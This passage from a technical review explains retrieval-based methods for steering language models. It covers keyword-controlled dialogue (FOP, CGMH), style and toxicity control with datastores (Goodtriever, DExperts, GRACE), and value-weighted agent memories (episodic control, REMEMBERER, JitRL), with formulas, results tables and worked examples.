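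The other main competitor was CGMH, which Miao, Zhou and colleagues presented in *CGMH* (2018). It begins with the bare list of keywords as its sentence and then edits it many times. At each step it picks a position and proposes to insert, delete or replace a word there, and it accepts or rejects the change by a rule (Metropolis–Hastings sampling) that makes the sentences settle into a chosen distribution:

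$$\pi(s) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(s) \cdot \chi(s)$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}(s)$ is the language model's probability for sentence $s$, and $\chi(s)$ is 1 if all the keywords are present and 0 otherwise. Removing a keyword gives the sentence probability zero, so the program always rejects that change. This suits an advertising slogan that must contain "BMW" and "sports", but in a conversation it forces the customer's first reply to contain every control word. Given nine words about a failed payment, CGMH's customer opened with "Myvalid credit card make me purchase minute we try to credit card", and its later replies were similar.

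Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried putting the control words at the start of the context, which they call prompting, and letting the model write without steering.

### Getting the words in, and getting them in on time

The tests used three collections of recorded conversations. MultiWoz 2.3 has more than 10,000 dialogues across five domains. TaskMaster-3 has 23,757 about booking cinema tickets, and the Action-Based Conversations Dataset (ABCD) has more than 10,000 in which customers bring problems to a shop's service agents. The control words came from the customer's side of the conversation and were chosen by tf-idf, a formula that favours words that are frequent in one text and rare in others. This makes the task easier than it might be with words a designer chose, because at least one real customer had already used all the control words in one conversation.

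One measure was long-term success. A separate model, trained to play the other speaker, held a simulated conversation with the steered customer, with ten replies from each side. The score is the share of control words that the customer used at any point, with "trying" counting as "try". Reciting the whole list in the first reply would earn a perfect score, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a test of timing that involves no simulation. They took each real customer reply in the test conversations, gave the system the true conversation up to that point, and had it write the next reply. A control word counted as correct only if the real customer had also used it in that same reply. Precision is the share of the system's control words that were correct, recall is the share of the real customer's control words that the system also used, and the F1 score combines them:

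$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Human raters then scored the simulated conversations from 1 to 5 on five qualities, with two raters for each example. The table gives three of these ratings, along with F1 and long-term success for lists of nine control words, both averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | Long-term success | F1 for timing | Fluency | Coherence | Diversity |
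|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.23 | 0.34 | 4.87 | 4.22 | 3.42 |
| Directed Beam Search | 0.42 | 0.28 | 4.60 | 2.90 | 3.10 |
| CGMH | 0.90 | 0.17 | 1.70 | 1.12 | 1.82 |
| FOP-retrieval | 0.82 | 0.39 | 4.81 | 2.82 | 4.35 |
| FOP-guided | 0.74 | 0.41 | 4.36 | 3.12 | 4.47 |

CGMH had the highest success score but by far the worst conversations, which is good evidence that success alone is a poor measure. A dummy method that output the whole word list in its first reply and added nothing after that got an F1 of 0.23 for timing, and CGMH did even worse. Directed Beam Search produced fluent sentences but used the words in list order, whether or not they fit the conversation. In its sample conversation, the agent asked for a username when the next word on the list was "minute", and the customer replied "crystalm minute".

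The FOP systems included most of the control words and mostly used them sensibly. Raters gave FOP-retrieval 4.77 and FOP-guided 4.53 for appropriate use of the words, compared with 3.65 for Directed Beam Search. FOP-retrieval included more of the words than FOP-guided because a copied reply keeps all its control words, while a guided model may drop some.

### Worse timing on varied conversations

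The timing averages look less impressive next to the model that nobody steered. It had no access to the control words, and still got an average F1 of 0.35, slightly above prompting and not far below FOP-guided's 0.41. The breakdown by dataset is more informative than the average:

| F1 for timing | MultiWoz | TaskMaster-3 | ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| FOP-retrieval | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
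| FOP-guided | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from ABCD, where guidance raised recall from 0.13 to 0.36 and lowered precision only from 0.68 to 0.60. The gain on cinema bookings was small. On MultiWoz, retrieval made the customer's timing of the words worse than it was without guidance.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the poor result on MultiWoz to the dataset's variety, which makes it hard to find a conversation that really resembles the present one. The sizes of the datasets fit this explanation. The training portions of MultiWoz and ABCD contain about the same number of conversations, 8,438 and 8,034, so a lack of data doesn't explain the poor result. But the MultiWoz conversations cover five domains, so a given situation has fewer close neighbours.

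The control words still appeared in the MultiWoz roll-outs. With nine words, FOP-retrieval's success was 0.72 on ABCD and averaged 0.82 across all three datasets, so it must have averaged about 0.87 on the other two. The timing was wrong on MultiWoz, at least by this strict standard. A simulated customer who mentions the price range one turn before the real customer did gets no credit, even if the conversation is natural. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest accepting words that appear within a few turns of the original. If unsteered models lost their lead under that rule, the MultiWoz result would look less like a failure.

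### Why the conversations didn't hang together

Human raters scored FOP only slightly below prompting on average across the five qualities, but much lower on coherence. For coherence, real conversations scored 4.92, prompted ones 4.22, and the FOP conversations 2.82 and 3.12. A 3 on this scale means that some of the customer's replies make sense together and some don't.

For example, in one sample conversation from FOP-guided, the customer first complains that a credit card keeps getting rejected. The agent offers to help, and the customer replies with a different problem, an invalid code from a promotional email. The agent asks about the card's expiry date, and the conversation returns to the card as if the code had never come up. Either complaint would be a reasonable thing to say to a helpful agent, but one customer is unlikely to switch between them like this.

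The likely cause is that FOP runs a new search at each turn, which also lets it adapt to the agent. Nothing ties the record chosen at one turn to the record chosen at the next, so the replies can come from different customers with different purchases and complaints. A program could prefer records that agree with the facts already stated, or stay with one record for as long as the agent's replies allowed, but neither FOP system does this.

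Retrieval may not fully explain the low coherence scores, though. Directed Beam Search, which retrieves nothing, scored 2.90, which was not significantly different from either FOP system's score. Prompting scored well partly because it changed so little, since a customer who uses two of the nine requested words has fewer chances to say something odd than one who uses seven.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

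Ramakrishnan and colleagues present FOP as a way to guide a model without further training, which is true only of the steering step. They had first fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) on the same conversations that filled the datastore. The model already wrote like the customers in the records before the program retrieved anything, which explains how it could time so many control words without being told them. Fine-tuning probably also improved the search, since the same model supplied the vectors. The published results therefore don't measure how well FOP would work with an off-the-shelf model and a folder of chat logs, the case that makes the method attractive.

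FOP-guided also had an advantage because it alone wrote ten replies and chose among them by counting control words. If a reply has a one in ten chance of containing some wanted word, the chance that at least one of ten replies contains it is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A fairer test would have given prompting the same ten attempts. Directed Beam Search does rank its candidates as it writes, but only for the control word it is currently targeting. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the effect of removing only one component, the sliding window, and success on ABCD fell from 0.69 to 0.56 without it. Still, the ranking step can't explain the main result, because FOP-retrieval has no such step and did better on long-term success.

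The comparison methods were also weaker than they needed to be. Miao and colleagues designed CGMH for single sentences. Directed Beam Search needs its words in a sensible order, but the task supplied them in no particular order. Pascual and colleagues had removed that requirement in their 2021 follow-up, which steers towards whichever unused word is closest in meaning to the next candidate, and steers more strongly until every word has appeared. That method would have been a more informative comparison, though it also doesn't account for what comes after the passage it is generating. Prompting was weak because GPT-2 was never trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuning on plain conversations did not teach it to treat a list of words at the start of the context as a request.

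The best-supported result is the narrower comparison with methods that force words in directly. In domains where the records were dense enough, choosing replies by how recorded conversations continued introduced more of the target words than Directed Beam Search did, and at better moments than either competing method.

### Later systems that learn from whole conversations

The premise that there are too many possible futures to search has weakened since 2022. In *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) agree that simulating conversations in full is impractical, citing earlier work that needed 740 seconds of search per turn. Their system, SCOPE, instead searches among vectors that represent conversations. It trains small networks on recorded conversations to predict how a conversation's vector will change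 after each turn and how much reward a given vector is worth. A language model proposes a few replies, and SCOPE explores many possible continuations of each without generating their text.

With one second of planning, SCOPE earned more reward than a search that had about 70 seconds and used a language model to simulate the other speaker. Looking more than four turns ahead helped little. The tests used a language model as the user and rewarded longer user replies and less harmful conversations. A vector might well capture such broad properties, but whether the word "oversized" will come up is a much finer detail. FOP's argument may therefore still hold for exact words even if it fails for looser goals.

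*METRO*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, also uses recorded conversations, but has a language model extract strategies from them. The transcripts are of experts in non-collaborative dialogues, where the speakers' aims conflict. *METRO* arranges the strategies in a "Strategy Forest", whose nodes are short-term responses and whose branches represent longer-term plans. The paper reports an average improvement of 9–10% over existing methods across two benchmarks. Planning over several turns might help replies fit together, but the average improvement doesn't isolate that effect.

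FOP also relies on a single recorded future, which may have gone well by luck. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with a system called SoPivot. It takes a finished simulated conversation and picks up to two turns where a different approach might have mattered. At each of these turns, it continues the conversation four times from the original reply and four times from each of two alternatives. A judge model scores each continuation from 0 to 10 for how well the speaker achieved their goal. SoPivot keeps the reply with the highest average score among those that reached at least 7 in at least one continuation. A language model then briefly describes when the winning approach applies and what it involves. At the start of a new conversation, SoPivot retrieves up to eight of these descriptions and adds them to the prompt of a frozen model,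 which may ignore them.

On SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social encounters, this raised the average goal score from 6.62 to 7.22. Gong and colleagues also tested a version in which a model used its own judgement to choose among the same three replies, without seeing any continuations, and it scored 6.94. So a little under half of the improvement came from observing what followed each reply, and the rest came from having stored advice. A rival system that also retrieves strategies scored 5.73, well below the model with no memory.

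These results support learning from futures in general more than they support FOP's method. SoPivot retrieves advice once and leaves the wording to the model, whereas FOP retrieves a sentence at every turn and pushes the model to follow it. The SOTOPIA tests also used simulated conversations and judges. Gong and colleagues note that human evaluation is still needed, and that stored social strategies could be misused to manipulate people.

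## Steering each word with examples of wanted and unwanted text

FOP picks a whole reply before the model writes anything, while other methods let the model write the sentence and intervene at every word. Their datastores hold the same kind of entry as the kNN-LM's, but are built from text already sorted by an attribute such as politeness or toxicity. For a context like "Thanks for your message, but", the neighbours in a datastore of polite text would show how polite writers continued.

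### One datastore per style

Trotta, Flek and Welch (2022), in *Nearest Neighbor Language Models for Stylistic Controllable Generation*, tried two ways of making a kNN-LM retrieve text in a chosen style. The first gave each style its own datastore. The second added 96 numbers representing style to the 1,024 representing context in the vectors that the search compares, so a polite passage and a rude one lie further apart even if they are about the same thing. When the user names a style, the search favours contexts that match in both content and style.

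Eleven students compared pairs of continuations for politeness, formality and toxicity. For style, they preferred the single-style datastores to a mixed one 51.8% of the time, and the style-aware vectors to ordinary ones 52.7% of the time. They preferred models with retrieval to models without it only 49.3% of the time. Each student answered a fifth of the 440 questions, which makes about 970 judgements, or roughly 320 for each comparison if evenly spread. At that number, chance alone would typically shift an even split by nearly three percentage points, about as much as the largest of these margins. When the goal was polite, formal or non-toxic text, however, the students leaned towards the mixed datastore, perhaps because the model had first learned from Wikipedia and already wrote that way.

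A separate datastore treats style as all or nothing, although a rude message may still show how to phrase a question about a refund. Nawezi, Flek and Welch (2023), in *Style Locality for Controllable Generation with kNN Language Models*, kept all the styles in one datastore and learned how much each neighbour should count. Earlier work on Wikipedia and program code had weighted neighbours by their place in the source, such as the same section or the same project. Nawezi and colleagues used two other facts: whether a neighbour has the same style as the present text, and whether it comes from the same dataset. Each combination $n$ has a learned multiplier $a_n$, which stretches or shrinks the distance $d$, so the neighbour's weight becomes

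$$e^{-a_n d}$$

A neighbour at distance 1.1 has a weight of 0.33 if the multiplier is 1 and 0.11 if it is 2. Using a separate datastore is the extreme case, where the multiplier for every other style is infinite.

The learned multipliers lowered perplexity by less than half a point, from 62.2, but human raters preferred the weighted system to the plain kNN-LM on style by 45% to 24%, with the rest ties. On fluency, they preferred the plain kNN-LM by 40% to 21%. Single-style datastores did slightly better than the weighted system on style (29% to 23%) but much worse on fluency (16% to 36%). Unlike Trotta and colleagues, Nawezi and colleagues therefore found no clear advantage in single-style datastores. Their version of the style-aware vectors lost on fluency by 8% to 79%.

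In these comparisons, stronger style usually came with worse fluency. Both style studies fine-tuned their models on the style data, so neither shows how a sorted datastore would affect a frozen model. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, dispute that the plain kNN-LM improves open-ended text.

### Why an average can't suppress a word

Like the kNN-LM, the style systems take a weighted average of the model's probabilities and the neighbours', so the result for each word always lies between the two. If the neighbours are polite messages that never contain an insult, giving them a quarter of the weight removes only a quarter of the insult's probability. A larger weight would remove more, but it would also make the rest of the sentence depend more on the stored text.

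A polite datastore has another limitation. It can't distinguish a word that polite people avoid from one that they merely had no occasion to use. A second datastore, filled with unwanted text, supplies the missing comparison. That is the purpose of the toxic datastore in Goodtriever, which Pozzobon and colleagues built for a frozen model. At every word, the program retrieves 1,024 neighbours from each of its two datastores. In logits, its rule of multiplying the model's probability by $(p^{+}/p^{-})^{\alpha}$ becomes

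$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

where $z$ is the model's logit for a word, and $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the logits from the non-toxic and toxic datastores. If a word is equally common in both, the difference is zero and the datastores leave its score alone. Only words that are more typical of one kind of text than of the other gain or lose.

Take a word to which the model gives 0.2, the non-toxic neighbours 0.3 and the toxic neighbours 0.1, with $\alpha$ at 2, the value that Pozzobon and colleagues used for most models. If all other words are pooled into one, they have 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the new probability is

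$$\frac{0.2 \times (0.3/0.1)^2}{0.2 \times (0.3/0.1)^2 + 0.8 \times (0.7/0.9)^2} = \frac{1.8}{1.8 + 0.484} \approx 0.79$$

An average of 0.2 and 0.3 could not be that high. The rule can lower a probability just as strongly. If the non-toxic neighbours give the word 0.1 and the toxic ones 0.3, its probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.017. It can fall this far because the toxic neighbours provide evidence against the word, whereas a single datastore can only provide evidence for other words.

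### Words that no neighbour used

The datastore gives a probability of exactly zero to any word that no neighbour used, which causes problems for a ratio. If a word is missing only from the non-toxic neighbours, the ratio is zero and the word becomes impossible. If it is missing only from the toxic ones, the ratio is infinite, and if it is missing from both, the ratio is undefined. Pozzobon and colleagues don't explain how their formula handles these cases.

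The usual remedy is to replace each zero with a very small number. A word that neither set of neighbours used then has a ratio of 1 and keeps the model's own score, which seems sensible. But a word that occurs once among the non-toxic neighbours and never among the toxic ones gets a large boost, even though that one occurrence may be chance. If its probability is 0.001 among the non-toxic neighbours and is set to 0.000001 among the toxic ones, the ratio is 1,000, and with $\alpha$ at 2 the boost is a factor of a million.

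Two of Goodtriever's settings limit the effect of accidental boosts. Before it consults the datastores, the program keeps only the most likely words that together make up 90% of the model's probability, so a boost can't bring in a word to which the model gives very little probability. It also divides the distances by a temperature of 100, which spreads the neighbours' weight more evenly over the words they cover.

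One experiment suggests how much coverage matters. Perplexity was about 30 when the program retrieved 1,024 toxic and 1,024 non-toxic neighbours, but rose to around 2,000 when it retrieved 1,024 toxic neighbours and only one non-toxic neighbour. A single non-toxic neighbour covers only one word, so the numerator of the ratio would have been zero for nearly every sensible candidate. Retrieving more neighbours also reduced toxicity.

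### Goodtriever against two extra language models

The method most similar to Goodtriever is *DExperts* (2021), by Liu, Sap and colleagues. It uses the same formula but takes $p^{+}$ from an expert, a language model given extra training on non-toxic text, and $p^{-}$ from an anti-expert, a language model given extra training on toxic text. Comparing the two systems is therefore close to a direct test of whether a datastore can replace a trained model.

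Pozzobon and colleagues filled their datastores with public comments that human annotators had labelled as toxic (about 264,000) or non-toxic (1.16 million). They gave GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) 10,000 harmless sentence openings and had it continue each one 25 times, for 20 tokens. Perspective API, an automatic service, scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all the openings. Toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5. They measured fluency roughly by the perplexity of the continuations under GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family.

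| System | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.3 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 |
| Goodtriever | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.1 |
| Goodtriever, toxic datastore only | 0.23 | 0.04 | 38.5 |

One opening describes a man being criticised and ends with "for referring to". A continuation from GPT-2 alone contained an obscenity and scored 0.71, while one from Goodtriever, "himself as 'Johnny Cash'", scored 0.01.

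DExperts removed slightly more toxicity, but Goodtriever was faster. GPT-2 Large alone took 0.0107 seconds to generate a 20-token continuation. Goodtriever increased this time by 77% and DExperts increased it by 212%. However, the experts in that test were as large as the main model, and DExperts can use smaller ones. In timings from the DExperts paper, a version with small experts took 56% as long as one with large experts. If the same proportion held in Pozzobon and colleagues' setup, DExperts with small experts would run about as fast as Goodtriever. Goodtriever's more lasting advantage is that the examples in its datastore can be changed without training a model.

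The version with only a toxic datastore uses the model's own probabilities in place of $p^{+}$. It suppressed toxicity almost as well as the full system, but its perplexity rose to 38.5. Most of the reduction in toxicity therefore seems to come from the toxic examples, while the non-toxic ones keep the text readable.

### How many examples it takes

The method worked with little text. In a smaller test with 100 openings, Pozzobon and colleagues varied the toxic datastore from ten thousand to ten million tokens and the non-toxic one from 500,000 to 40 million. Expected maximum toxicity never exceeded 0.26. The best score, 0.19, came from one million toxic and ten million non-toxic tokens, only a fraction of the full collection.

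The relative size of the two datastores affected the quality of the writing more than its toxicity. With ten million tokens in the toxic datastore, perplexity was 98 when the non-toxic datastore held 500,000 and 29 when it held 40 million. With only ten thousand toxic tokens, perplexity fell below 20, but the text had become repetitive, so the lower score didn't mean better writing. Pozzobon and colleagues guess that a small toxic datastore may limit the model to a handful of safe sentences, though they didn't test this.

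They also replaced the human labels with automatic ones and got a better toxicity score, 0.18 instead of 0.22, from datastores less than a tenth of the full size. This could help anyone who can't afford annotators, but Perspective API both assigned the labels and graded the results. Datastores sorted this way would naturally be good at avoiding text that Perspective API rates as toxic, which may not be quite the same as text that people find offensive.

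### Adding new kinds of toxicity

Insults change over time, and a fixed filter will miss new ones. To imitate this change, Pozzobon and colleagues kept the non-toxic datastore fixed and added toxic comments one subject at a time: politics, Muslims, race, LGBTQ people and Christians. Each subject contributed about 1,300 to 2,400 comments. The openings were now toxic too, which makes the task harder.

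GPT-2 Large by itself had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.63 on these openings. Goodtriever reduced it to 0.40 after all five additions. DExperts reached 0.37 when the researchers retrained its experts at each step on all the data collected so far, and 0.46 when they trained them only on the newest subject. Training on only the newest subject tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A datastore avoids this because new entries don't alter the old ones. Full retraining worked slightly better than Goodtriever, but it takes more computation with every addition.

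### Larger and newer models

The 2023 tests covered seven models from three families, GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Expected maximum toxicity fell by 24% to 48% in every model, with no clear trend by size. The weakest result came from an OPT model, and the researchers had to reduce $\alpha$ to 0.5 for that family.

The largest model on which Goodtriever seems to have been tested is the 13-billion-parameter version of mGPT, a multilingual model. In *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), Goodtriever reduced that model's expected maximum toxicity from 0.46 to 0.30. On a 1.3-billion-parameter version, it reduced toxicity from 0.44 to 0.28, while DExperts reduced it to 0.33. Goodtriever's lead depended on the data, which for both systems consisted of the same English comments translated into every language. When each language had different comments,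 DExperts' reduction in Arabic, Hindi and Korean rose from 12% to 43%, above the 31% that Goodtriever achieved with the shared comments. Training can transfer what a model learns in one language to another, which is harder to do with a lookup.

All of these models are small by present standards, and none is a modern assistant. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found relatively low toxicity in most of the models it tested, even under prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. Goodtriever has less to remove from such models, so its gains on GPT-2 probably overstate what it would add today. Recent detoxification studies have mostly moved on to editing a model's internal activations. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) used Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) used models including a version of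 Mistral 7B, but both compared their methods with others that change the model's internals, not with a datastore. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites Goodtriever but wrongly describes it as a source of examples for rewriting a finished draft.

### Retrieval with trained parts

Goodtriever relies on somebody having labelled the text. Wen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, trained a classifier to do the labelling, so that they could use ordinary unlabelled text. GRACE finds stored contexts similar to the present one and picks out two groups, those whose next word leads towards the wanted attribute and those whose next word leads away from it. It adds the difference between their predictions to the model's own:

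$$\lambda\,(p^{+} - p^{-}) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}$$

This is still a linear mix, but the subtraction can make a word less likely. The classifier then checks the chosen word. In Wen and colleagues' example, the text so far is "The event seems", the wanted sentiment is positive and the first choice is "uneventful". The classifier rejects this word, the program shifts its search vector towards positive text, and the second search yields "perfect".

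Human raters gave the model without retrieval 2.54 out of 5 for matching the wanted sentiment and 3.78 for quality. With the strongest setting of GRACE, the sentiment score rose to 4.08 and quality fell to 2.70. When Wen and colleagues selected records by attribute and ignored similarity, quality fell to 1.56 because the records had the wanted attribute but were irrelevant to the context. When they left out the subtraction, the output resembled the stored text, such as film reviews. Raters scored this resemblance at 4.03, compared with 1.57 for the full system. An unwanted set is therefore useful even when its content is unobjectionable, because subtracting it cancels whatever the two sets have in common.

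A system can also be controlled by restricting which neighbours it may use. Wiseman, Backurs and Stratos (2021), in *Data-to-text Generation by Splicing Together Nearest Neighbors*, trained a model to describe restaurants from tables of facts by cutting and joining pieces of similar descriptions. To get descriptions of at least three sentences, which made up about 8% of the training examples, they allowed only neighbours of that length. The splicing model, which can copy long pieces of text with their structure intact, complied 87.2% of the time, while a model that copied from neighbours one word at a time complied 73.5% of the time.

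Wiseman and colleagues suggest that a system restricted to approved neighbours might avoid harmful or biased text. The restriction would make the output easy to trace, but it would not guarantee harmless text, because their model can also insert single words from a general vocabulary, and harmless pieces can combine into a harmful or false sentence. The model's output sometimes contradicted the table it described because the model had copied a phrase without replacing the wrong details.

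### Whoever edits the datastore sets the direction

An operator can correct Goodtriever by adding or deleting a comment, without changing the model's weights. This also makes it easy to misuse. Anyone who controls the program can swap the two datastores, with no training or new data. The swap inverts the ratio, so the word that rose from 0.2 to 0.79 in the worked case would instead fall to 0.017, and words typical of toxic comments would rise. Pozzobon and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their ethics statement.

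Smaller edits, which would be harder to notice, could also do harm. In the test with new kinds of toxicity, the most characteristic words in the toxic comments about Muslims were "muslim", "muslims" and "islam", and those for comments about LGBTQ people included "gay" and "gays". Adding such comments to the toxic datastore without changing the non-toxic one could teach the system to avoid mentioning these groups at all. Pozzobon and colleagues didn't measure whether their method increases bias against marginalised groups, though they cite earlier work on detoxification that raised the concern. Adding ordinary, friendly comments about the same groups to the non-toxic datastore would be a sensible precaution, to keep the ratio for their names close to 1.

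### A label is an easier target than an event

Toxicity suits word-by-word control because a reader can judge it from the words themselves, without knowing what happened next. Goodtriever labels whole comments, so the label attached to a word also reflects the rest of the comment. But the comments average about 35 tokens, and one person wrote each of them from start to finish. A sale, by contrast, depends on what a customer does many turns later.

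A shop could apply the formula to its chats, using those that led to a sale as one datastore and those that didn't as the other. But most single words would be almost unrelated to the outcome. After "How can I", the next word might be "help" in 90% of the neighbours from successful chats and 89% of those from unsuccessful ones. With $\alpha$ at 2, the ratio would raise the word's score by about 2%, whereas a word three times as common in the wanted datastore as in the unwanted one would have its score multiplied by nine. A larger $\alpha$ would strengthen the faint signal and any accidental differences between the two sets of chats equally.

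## Weighting actions by the results that followed them

Many tasks depend on larger choices whose results are easier to trace than the effect of writing "help" instead of "assist" in a sales chat. For example, an agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task step by step, might be looking for customer reviews on a shop's admin site. It can click "Catalog" or "Marketing", and only one of them leads to the reviews. A datastore for such tasks can pair each situation with the action taken and a score for how well things went afterwards. The scores make failures worth keeping. If six earlier attempts clicked "Catalog" and none found the reviews, the agent has a good reason to click something else, which it couldn't learn from a datastore of successes alone.

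### Episodic control

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. These programs usually adjust a neural network in small steps, so a good action found by chance may need many repetitions before it changes the program's behaviour. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, tested a faster alternative inspired by the role of the hippocampus in memory. Their program kept a table of the highest return each action had ever produced in each situation, and it took the action with the highest entry. In a new situation, it estimated each action's return by averaging that action's entries from the $k$ most similar situations.

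On five Atari games, this program improved faster at first than the neural networks it was compared with, though some of them later overtook it on two of the games. Between 10% and 60% of the situations in the Atari games exactly matched a stored one. In three-dimensional mazes, fewer than 0.1% did, but the program still learned quickly, so it didn't depend on exact repeats.

Keeping the highest return makes sense if an action always has the same result. Otherwise, one lucky run can leave an entry permanently too high, because the rule never lowers it. Blundell and colleagues acknowledged that their rule was unsuited to unpredictable environments. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) describes a version by Gershman and Daw that averages the returns of the retrieved memories instead.

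Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, also moved from the best result to a running estimate. Their program keeps a separate memory for each action and estimates the action's value from its 50 nearest neighbours:

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_i w_i Q_i, \qquad w_i \propto \frac{1}{\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2 + \delta}$$

Here $h$ is the vector for the current situation, $h_i$ is a stored vector, $Q_i$ is the return estimated for it, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The calculation is similar to the kNN-LM's, except that the neighbours contribute returns instead of next words.

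The program's memory helped it learn faster than five systems without this kind of memory, but the advantage shrank as those systems got more data. After a million frames of play, the program's median score across 57 Atari games was 16.7%, on a scale where 100% is human level, and none of the other five had passed 0.4%. By 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play, the program had reached 83.3%, but the best of the other five had reached 89.0%.

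### Encouraged and discouraged actions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Semi-Parametric Reinforcement Learning Agents*, brought the method to language models with a system called REMEMBERER. Each of its records holds a task, what the agent saw, what it did, and an estimate of the return. The estimate for an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best known action in the next situation:

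$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

Weighting actions by later results passes credit back to earlier steps. A wrong click at the start of a shopping trip may cause no trouble until the agent buys the wrong item, and a system that reacts only to immediate errors would miss the connection. For short shopping tasks, REMEMBERER used all the discounted rewards up to the end of the task.

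REMEMBERER then puts similar records into the model's prompt as examples, with high-value actions under the heading "Encouraged" and low-value ones under "Discouraged". In one example, where the task is to buy a citrus deodorant, opening a suitable product's page has a value of 1.0 and opening a wrong product's page has a value of 0.0. Adding these records raised a GPT-3.5 model's success rate from 29% to 39% on 100 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online store. But ReAct, which prompts the model to reason before acting and has no such memory, reached 36%, so this is weak evidence that the memory itself helps.

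When value estimates are given in a prompt, how much a value of 0.8 affects the output also depends on how the model interprets it. Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning (JitRL) removes this dependence by adding the estimates to the model's logits.

### How JitRL estimates what an action is worth

Li and colleagues designed JitRL for using websites and playing text adventure games. After each attempt, an evaluator language model reads the whole attempt and gives every step a reward. On websites, the rewards run from −3 to +3. The sign shows whether the step was useful or harmful and the size shows how certain the evaluator is, so a minor click that was plainly useful can get 3, while an important one of doubtful value gets 1.

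The program turns these rewards into a return for each step:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ was 0.5 for the games and 0.1 for the websites. If three steps earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the first step's return is 2.75 with the games' discount and 1.23 with the websites', where most of it is the step's own reward. On websites, JitRL therefore depends less on adding up later rewards than its formula suggests. What happens later still affects a step's return, but mainly through the judgement of the evaluator model, which has seen how the attempt continued. Li and colleagues acknowledge that wrong credit from the evaluator can make the agent worse.

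Each record holds a state, an action and a return. The state is a short text description. For a website, it consists of the page's address and the earlier actions that determine what the page now shows. Placeholders replace details such as customer numbers in the address, so the edit pages for customers 123 and 456 count as the same kind of page. The program measures similarity by dividing the number of tokens that two descriptions share by the number that appear in either. In a test on two games, text summaries worked better than embedding vectors, with which the program often confused different places that had similar descriptions.

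To choose an action in state $s$, the program retrieves up to $k$ neighbours. Suppose it finds $n$ of them, and the agent took action $a$ in $n_a$ of those. The program averages the returns of all the neighbours and of the $n_a$ separately:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{G_1 + \dots + G_n}{n}, \qquad \hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n_a} \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} G_i$$

The estimated advantage of $a$ is the difference, $\hat{A} = \hat{Q} - \hat{V}$.

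An action that no neighbour tried has no average return, so the program has to assign it a value. With probability $\lambda$, it uses $\hat{V}(s) + \alpha/n$, the neighbours' average return plus a bonus that shrinks as the number of neighbours $n$ grows. With $\alpha$ at 5, as in the experiments, the bonus is 0.5 for ten neighbours and 2.5 for two. The program added this bonus 65% of the time in games but 5% of the time on websites, where it presumably had less to gain from experimenting. Otherwise it sets the value to zero. Li and colleagues call this neutral, but its effect depends on the neighbours. An untried action has an advantage of −2 if their average return is 2, and an advantage of 2 if their average is −2. The zero value therefore favours untried actions when the tried ones have gone badly, which seems sensible.

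### One decision worked through

Suppose four neighbours come back. Two took action $a$, with returns of 0.9 and 0.7, and two took action $b$, with returns of 0.2 and 0.2. The average for $a$ is 0.8, the average for $b$ is 0.2, and the average of all four is 0.5. The advantages are therefore 0.3 and −0.3. JitRL changes each logit $z$ by

$$z'(s, a) = z(s, a) + \beta \hat{A}(s, a)$$

With $\beta$ at 2, the logit of $a$ rises by 0.6 and that of $b$ falls by 0.6. If the model by itself gave $a$ a probability of 0.3 and $b$ 0.7, the new probability of $a$ is

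$$\frac{0.3\, e^{0.6}}{0.3\, e^{0.6} + 0.7\, e^{-0.6}} = \frac{0.547}{0.931} \approx 0.59$$

The model preferred $b$, and four records have reversed that.

Subtracting $\hat{V}$ doesn't change this result, because it lowers every logit by the same amount and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Using 0.8 and 0.2 directly would also give 0.59. The subtraction does affect a rescaling step that Li and colleagues describe in an appendix, where the program divides the advantages by the candidates' largest absolute advantage before adding them to the logits. In the example, 0.3 and −0.3 become 1 and −1, and the same $\beta$ raises the probability of $a$ to 0.96.

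The rescaling keeps the adjustment in a fixed range whatever the size of the rewards, but it discards the size of the difference between the actions' average rewards. If the two actions had averaged 0.51 and 0.49, their advantages would also have become 1 and −1. A negligible difference between a few noisy records can therefore adjust the model as much as a large one.

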